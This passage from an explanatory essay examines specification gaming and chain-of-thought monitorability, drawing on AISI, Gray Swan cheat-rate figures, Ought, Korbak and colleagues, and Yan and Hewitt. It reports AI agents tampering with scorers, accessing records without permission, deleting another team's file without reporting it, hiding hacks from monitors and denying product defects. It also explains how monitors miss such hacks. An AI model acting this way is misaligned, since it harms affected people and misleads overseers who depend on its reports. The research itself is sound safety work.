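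Models sometimes break rules they have evidently understood. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes two examples from AISI's hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

The repair is arguably gaming because the company's intention always included limits on how the agent could do the work. If the agent had asked for permission to read the records, the company would have refused, even if this meant losing payments for another week.

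One reply is that these limits belong in the target. What the company wants is a world in which payments arrive *and* nobody has read customers' records without permission. Let $h$ be the full history of what happens, including how the agent works. Let $F(h)$ be 1 if the fault is gone, and $L(h)$ be 1 if the agent has respected the limits. The target is then

$$W(h) = F(h)\,L(h)$$

In the example, $F$ is 1 and $L$ is 0, so the agent passed the check but missed the target. This is ordinary specification gaming, and it fits DeepMind's definition without an exception.

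The reply works, but it means that a goal can be outcome-based in the world-target sense and still be partly about how the result is reached. Someone who accepts the reply can't then treat "outcome" and "process" as opposites, at least in this sense.

A better check of the patch can't solve the problem either. Suppose one agent finds the fault by permitted means and another by reading the records, and they write the same patch $y$. Both then get the same reward $R(x,y)$, however many tests the company adds. Loss reward can't distinguish them either, because the same patch will be running in both cases. Hard-coded answers are different, since a test on a new input can expose them. To discourage the forbidden route, the company has to score the trace, or monitor access to the records and use that in the reward. It could also remove the password from the settings file, which would close this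 route without changing the reward.

Another risk of including limits in the target is that people will add them afterwards. If a designer can declare any unwelcome method contrary to the original intention, every surprising success could count as gaming. AISI's definition largely avoids this by requiring a breach of the scope or the stated rules, but it can miss breaches of a limit so obvious that nobody wrote it down.

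Some limits exist only to protect a measurement. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves an evaluation task using information that the evaluators didn't intend it to use and that wouldn't be available in the setting they are imitating. Suppose an agent fixes a software fault by copying a published repair. This is good engineering for a company that wants the fault gone, but it is gaming for an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can work out a repair by itself, because the passing patch is only an indicator of that ability and copying makes the indicator wrong.

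How people draw these boundaries affects how common gaming appears to be. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 237 as unauthorised access. If only reward hacking counts as gaming, it makes up 6.0% of the reports. Including unauthorised access would raise that to between 6.6% and 12.6%, depending on how many reports have both labels.

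### Counting how often agents cheat

The most recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, including several that Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
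| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

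According to Faisal, cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A simple check of the available space would have passed, but the deletion was cheating because it harmed the other team.

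Gray Swan's count therefore uses the world-target sense, with limits on the route included in the target. It doesn't depend on whether a score covers only the final result or whether a program computes it. But Gray Swan's explanation of where cheating comes from, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that when a check decides the reward, training can teach a model to satisfy the check and leave the real work undone. This plausibly explains tampering with a scorer but is less obviously relevant to the deleted file. The table doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash fooled a scorer in 62.8% of its runs, or that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra with few checked answers, though someone who read it alongside the explanation might conclude either. Its figures combine several kinds of misbehaviour and describe finished models, not how developers trained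 them.

Even the low rates matter if an agent often has a chance to cheat. Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents get such chances many times a day. If an agent has 20 independent chances a day and cheats on 0.8% of them, its probability of cheating at least once that day is $1 - 0.992^{20}$, or about 15%. If it cheats on 4.1% of them, the probability is about 57%.

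These rates aren't directly comparable with other counts. AISI uses a language model to read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions, and treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cheating. Efroni plants detectable exploits in coding tasks, and a program records when an agent uses one. No human or language model has to judge the agent's behaviour, but the program can't be expected to detect an exploit that nobody planted. If an agent deleted another team's file, Gray Swan would count it as a cheat. AISI would count it only if the deletion was outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and Efroni's method would count it only if someone had planted that opportunity.

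## How mixing the senses distorts safety advice about process and reasoning

AISI's monitor can catch an agent cheating only if the agent's reasoning or actions show it, so it matters how training affects what a model writes while it reasons. Two well-known pieces of advice on this seem to conflict. In 2022, Ought advised developers to supervise process, not outcomes. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations later warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that supervising the reasoning process could make a model's chain of thought a less faithful record of how it reaches its decisions. That is a reason to score outputs alone. A developer who thinks "process" means the same thing in both pieces of advice can't follow both.

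### Safety by construction

Ought argues that nobody knows how to specify some goals, such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers use proxies for these goals, and Ought expects AI systems to eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is an easier way to score well than doing the work.

The alternative is to trust a system because of how people built it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and plan well, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought calls the equivalent for AI "safety by construction". If people understand each part's role and have good arguments that the part will fill it, they don't need to train on a measure of the final result, so the system has no such measure to game. This would also help with tasks whose results arrive too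 late to train on, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead.

Ought admits that process-based systems may not stay process-based. A developer can almost always improve a system on any single metric by training all its parts together, but the parts then soon lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems have already replaced more structured ones. The argument for process-based systems also depends on people judging the parts correctly, because they may approve a part that only appears to fill its role.

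### Reasoning that nobody scores

Korbak and colleagues discuss reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't score this text directly. Training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, so it may contain things that training penalises in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. A monitor, usually another language model, can read the text and flag suspicious cases.

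Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful. First, models need it for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. When a task requires a longer series of dependent steps than those layers can perform, the model has to use the written text as working memory. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less reliable.

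Scoring a model's reasoning trace during training could make the trace less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Suppose the payment agent twice submits the patch that recognises the test accounts, and only one of the two traces mentions this. If training scores only the patch, both attempts earn 1 and neither trace has an advantage. If a reviewer also deducts 0.3 for the admission, training reinforces the trace that leaves it out, even though the patch is just as bad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor made misbehaviour less visible in the reasoning without removing it.

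Korbak and colleagues think some forms of process supervision might substantially improve alignment, and that a dramatic improvement could justify making reasoning slightly harder to monitor. They therefore don't conclude that developers should never score reasoning.

### Two things called process

Ought uses "process" to mean a series of meaningful steps that people can approve, such as choosing which studies to include in a literature review. Korbak and colleagues use "process supervision" to mean shaping the reasoning text itself, for example to make it shorter or to keep offensive content out of it. An edit proposed by the payment agent is therefore a process step for Ought but an output for Korbak and colleagues.

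| What training could score | Ought | Korbak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning before an action | Limit how much of it people can't interpret | Scoring it may make it less informative |
| The proposed action | Score it before the results are known | It is an output, so scoring it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning |
| What happens afterwards | Avoid training on it | Their argument doesn't address it |

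Mixing up the two meanings can lead developers to make bad decisions. A developer who has read Ought might score every line of a model's private reasoning to make the model safer. Another who has read Korbak and colleagues might replace edit review with loss reward because loss reward is "outcome-based", although their argument doesn't support judging edits by a month of real consequences rather than by an engineer's approval.

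Clarifying the terms doesn't resolve all of the disagreement. Ought wants to limit opaque computation, and hours of unscored reasoning hardly counts as a component whose role people have checked. So a developer can combine the two pieces of advice only by adopting Ought's view of which steps to approve and when, while giving up some of its demands about how the system works inside.

### Approving actions and leaving the reasoning alone

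The combined scheme is a form of edit review. The engineer scores the payment agent's proposed edit in advance, without seeing the agent's reasoning. A monitor reads the reasoning and can block the edit or call in a second engineer, but its verdict never affects the reward.

Let $s_i$ be the state of the work before step $i$, $c_i$ the private reasoning, $a_i$ the edit, $r^A$ the engineer's approval, and $b_i$ the average approval for the agent's alternative edits. Training moves the weights in the direction

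$$\big(r^A(s_i,a_i)-b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(c_i\mid s_i)+\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,c_i)\big]$$

The approval doesn't depend on the reasoning $c_i$, so two traces that lead to the same edit get the same score. But $c_i$ still appears in the second bracket, because training makes whatever reasoning came before an approved edit more likely.

Foresight approval doesn't help if a single bad edit looks good to the engineer. The monitor can help in that case, because the agent's reasoning may reveal what is wrong with the edit.

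The scheme takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge each action or at least train a model to do so. The company also can't train on the month's losses, and it misses any good strategy that the engineers wouldn't have approved. Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent to earn less measured reward than an ordinary one almost by definition. A competitor that trains on results could therefore show better measured results, which is the pressure Ought describes.

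Training may also change the reasoning unintentionally. The same weights produce the reasoning and the edits, so training the edits to look good to an engineer might also train the model to produce reasoning that looks good. Korbak and colleagues describe a slower version of this problem. If developers use the monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks, they may gradually select for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, even though no single run rewards such reasoning.

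Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its edit to the engineer, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Training then scores the explanation too, so it deserves less trust than the private reasoning, even if the two look alike.

Developers can also break the rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI has had similar incidents, and in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of monitorability from them, though they couldn't rule out effects that are harder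 to measure. They still expect that enough pressure on the reasoning would degrade it, and OpenAI still aims not to grade it.

Finally, models may come to need written reasoning less. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that models reason better without writing anything down when their base model predicts text better, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. If the trend continues, models will make a growing share of bad edits without needing to write anything incriminating, and leaving the text unscored won't help with those.

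### Readable reasoning that reveals little

Even if purely outcome-based training leaves a model's reasoning readable, as many people hope, the reasoning may not be informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, which measures whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning without help. A trace could score 4 and still leave out the reason for the model's answer.

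Researchers also measure how well models can control their reasoning text on request, for instance by avoiding a certain word. Low control is reassuring because it suggests that a model would struggle to disguise its thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which most models managed this less than 10% of the time, and in which RLVR reduced the control of open-weight models more than tenfold. However, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control, and they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. So it isn't settled whether reinforcement learning raises or lowers control, and neither study directly measures whether a model's reasoning reveals a reward hack.

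Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured this by training three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron) on three tasks, scoring only the final outputs. For each task, they trained one version of the model on a reward that matched the stated instruction and another on a reward that contradicted it. Both versions saw the same prompts, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a suspicious hint in the prompt.

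| Task | Instruction | Contradictory reward | Hack rate with matching reward | Hack rate with contradictory reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceed the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Prefer the one from Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Pass at least one test and fail at least one | 11–15% | 59–67% |

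The judging task used pairs of responses that people had liked equally, so a fair judge would score each 0.5. The contradictory reward was highest for giving Gemini's response 0.9. None of the three models strongly favored Gemini's responses before training, so they had to learn the preference during it.

Across all models and tasks, the hack rate averaged 0.87 under the contradictory rewards and 0.05 in the control models. A monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, read the instruction, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim. It flagged only 18% of the hacking attempts.

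Yan and Hewitt summarise the monitor's performance in two scores. The simpler one measures whether the monitor can tell which reward a model was trained on:

$$P(\text{flag}\mid \text{contradictory reward})\times P(\text{no flag}\mid \text{matching reward})$$

A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flipped a coin would score 0.25. The average was 0.17, mainly because the monitor missed many hacks. The other score is based on individual attempts. It rises when the monitor flags attempts that hack and falls when it flags attempts that don't, with an adjustment for hacks that would have happened anyway. In the coding task, for example, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time after training on the contradictory reward and 15% of the time in the control version. Training therefore accounts for 52 of the 67 points, so the monitor needs to flag only 78% of the hacks to get full credit for catching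 hacks. The average for this score was 0.13.

The models mostly reasoned about the instruction while their outputs followed the reward. In the length task, some answers were three times the length limit, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The monitor did better when the reasoning included a draft of the program to check.

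A better monitor helped only when the reasoning contained evidence to find. Replacing the weaker gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-5.6-luna raised the two scores by about 0.1 on average, but it didn't catch more hacks in the judging task. In the length task, unlike the judging task, the reasoning did affect the answers. When Yan and Hewitt gave the same reasoning to the original, untrained models, those models also exceeded the limit in 85–93% of cases. The reasoning tended to list many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer even without a stated plan to break the limit.

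These rewards are harsher than most real mistakes. A faulty test suite usually accepts sound programs as well as some bad ones, but in this coding task a program that passed every test received no reward. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of how often monitors miss hacks in ordinary training. To partly address this, Yan and Hewitt repeated the length task without the word limit in the prompt, so the reward no longer contradicted the prompt. The average scores still fell, from 0.21 to 0.19 for individual attempts and from 0.32 to 0.23 for identifying the reward. Both scores rose for gpt-oss-120b because its reasoning listed even more topics. The averages suggest that the problem can occur without an open contradiction, though they tested this on only one task.

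All the training in this experiment was outcome-based in the final-result sense. When the rewards contradicted the instructions, the training wasn't outcome-based in the world-target sense, because it rewarded outputs other than the ones the instructions asked for. The claim that "outcome-based training keeps reasoning honest" sounds plausible partly because it suggests both senses at once. Reasoning about the instruction is a fair guide to the output when the reward and the instruction agree. But if they differ, the reasoning can follow one while the output follows the other, even though nobody scored the reasoning.

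The combined scheme also has this problem. An engineer's approval is a score on outputs, and engineers have preferences that aren't in any instruction. If they consistently approve short edits, the payment agent may learn to leave out necessary checks while its reasoning is still about how to stop the losses. Yan and Hewitt didn't test foresight approval, but their explanation doesn't depend on whether the score comes before or after the action.

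### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt base their remedy on their observation that models reason about what is in the prompt. The remedy does not require anyone to know in advance what the hack is. During an ordinary training run, they save outputs and rewards for 50 extra prompts. They select the five prompts on which rewards varied most, and a language model proposes eight descriptions of what seems to increase the reward. They then add each description to the untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward most.

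They then start a new run from the untrained model and put the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. The training update treats these attempts as answers to the ordinary prompt, without the description, so the model learns to mention the reward unprompted. They leave the description out of the other half because, in early trials, nearly every trace produced with it mentioned the reward. Traces that mentioned the reward therefore earned both high and low scores, so training did not favour mentioning it.

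After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking attempts instead of 18%. Its score for individual attempts rose by 24 points, from 0.13 to 0.37, and its score for identifying the reward rose by 42 points, from 0.17 to 0.59. One coding trace contained the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The two gains differ partly because the researchers didn't count a program that fails every test as a hack. A monitor that correctly recognises an attempt to fail some tests therefore loses points if the program fails them all.

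The remedy makes hacking easier to see but does little to stop it. The average hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79. The remedy also causes false alarms. In the judging task, the correct reward was described roughly as favouring a tie regardless of quality. Control models that repeated this description looked suspicious, although they were doing what the researchers wanted.

The description may be more useful than the retrained model. One description for the coding task called the reward an "anti-correctness signal", and a developer who read that could fix the reward. A good description would probably be harder to find for an ordinary faulty test suite, where most high-scoring programs are correct and only a few exploit the faults.

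The reward in this method never depends on the reasoning, so the method technically follows the advice against scoring reasoning, but it still deliberately changes what the model writes.

### Rewarding reasoning for predicting the output

Anwar and colleagues go further and do score the reasoning, but for how much it reveals about the output and not for how good it looks. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $G$ traces $c_1,\dots,c_G$ with outputs $y_1,\dots,y_G$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

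$$r_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log \pi(y_i\mid x,c_i)-\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\pi(y_i\mid x,c_k)\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for the same prompt. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the bracket comes to about 1.07. If all four traces read "Output code", the output is equally likely after each and the reward is zero.

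Training focuses on the least informative traces. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, since otherwise it could raise its reward by inventing a private code. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what any particular monitor looks for.

The researchers tried this on models whose reasoning had become less informative for three different reasons. One was training for brevity. Judged by a language model that rated how complete and legible the reasoning was, their method recovered 56% of the loss on a set of hard science questions and kept 80% of the savings in length. (Whether brevity does harm depends on the measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect that a change to the input had changed the answer, and found that this ability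 mostly survived.)

Another model had learned to conceal its hacks after training against a monitor. Before the new training, a monitor caught 1.4% of these hacks. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest attempts. The share of attempts containing hacks also fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, although the training objective doesn't include correctness. Anwar and colleagues found that these improvements came mostly from the model producing different reasoning, which led to sound code. Because there were fewer hacks to detect after training, and perhaps different ones, the change in detection rate doesn't measure candour alone.

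In the last case, a customer-support model had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and to be less open about this in its reasoning. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The method also helped with models that had not been deliberately damaged. On three collections of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a model would respond safely. One monitor's balanced accuracy on the HarmBench collection rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, where guessing would give 50%. These were all controlled experiments, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would carry over to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

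A trace can also predict the output without explaining it. In Yan and Hewitt's judging task, the reasoning often ended with the scores the model was about to give. If the scores varied between attempts, such a trace would earn a high reward under this formula even without mentioning Gemini. If the model gave Gemini 0.9 every time, each trace would predict the output about equally well, and the reward would be close to zero whether or not the reasoning mentioned the bias.
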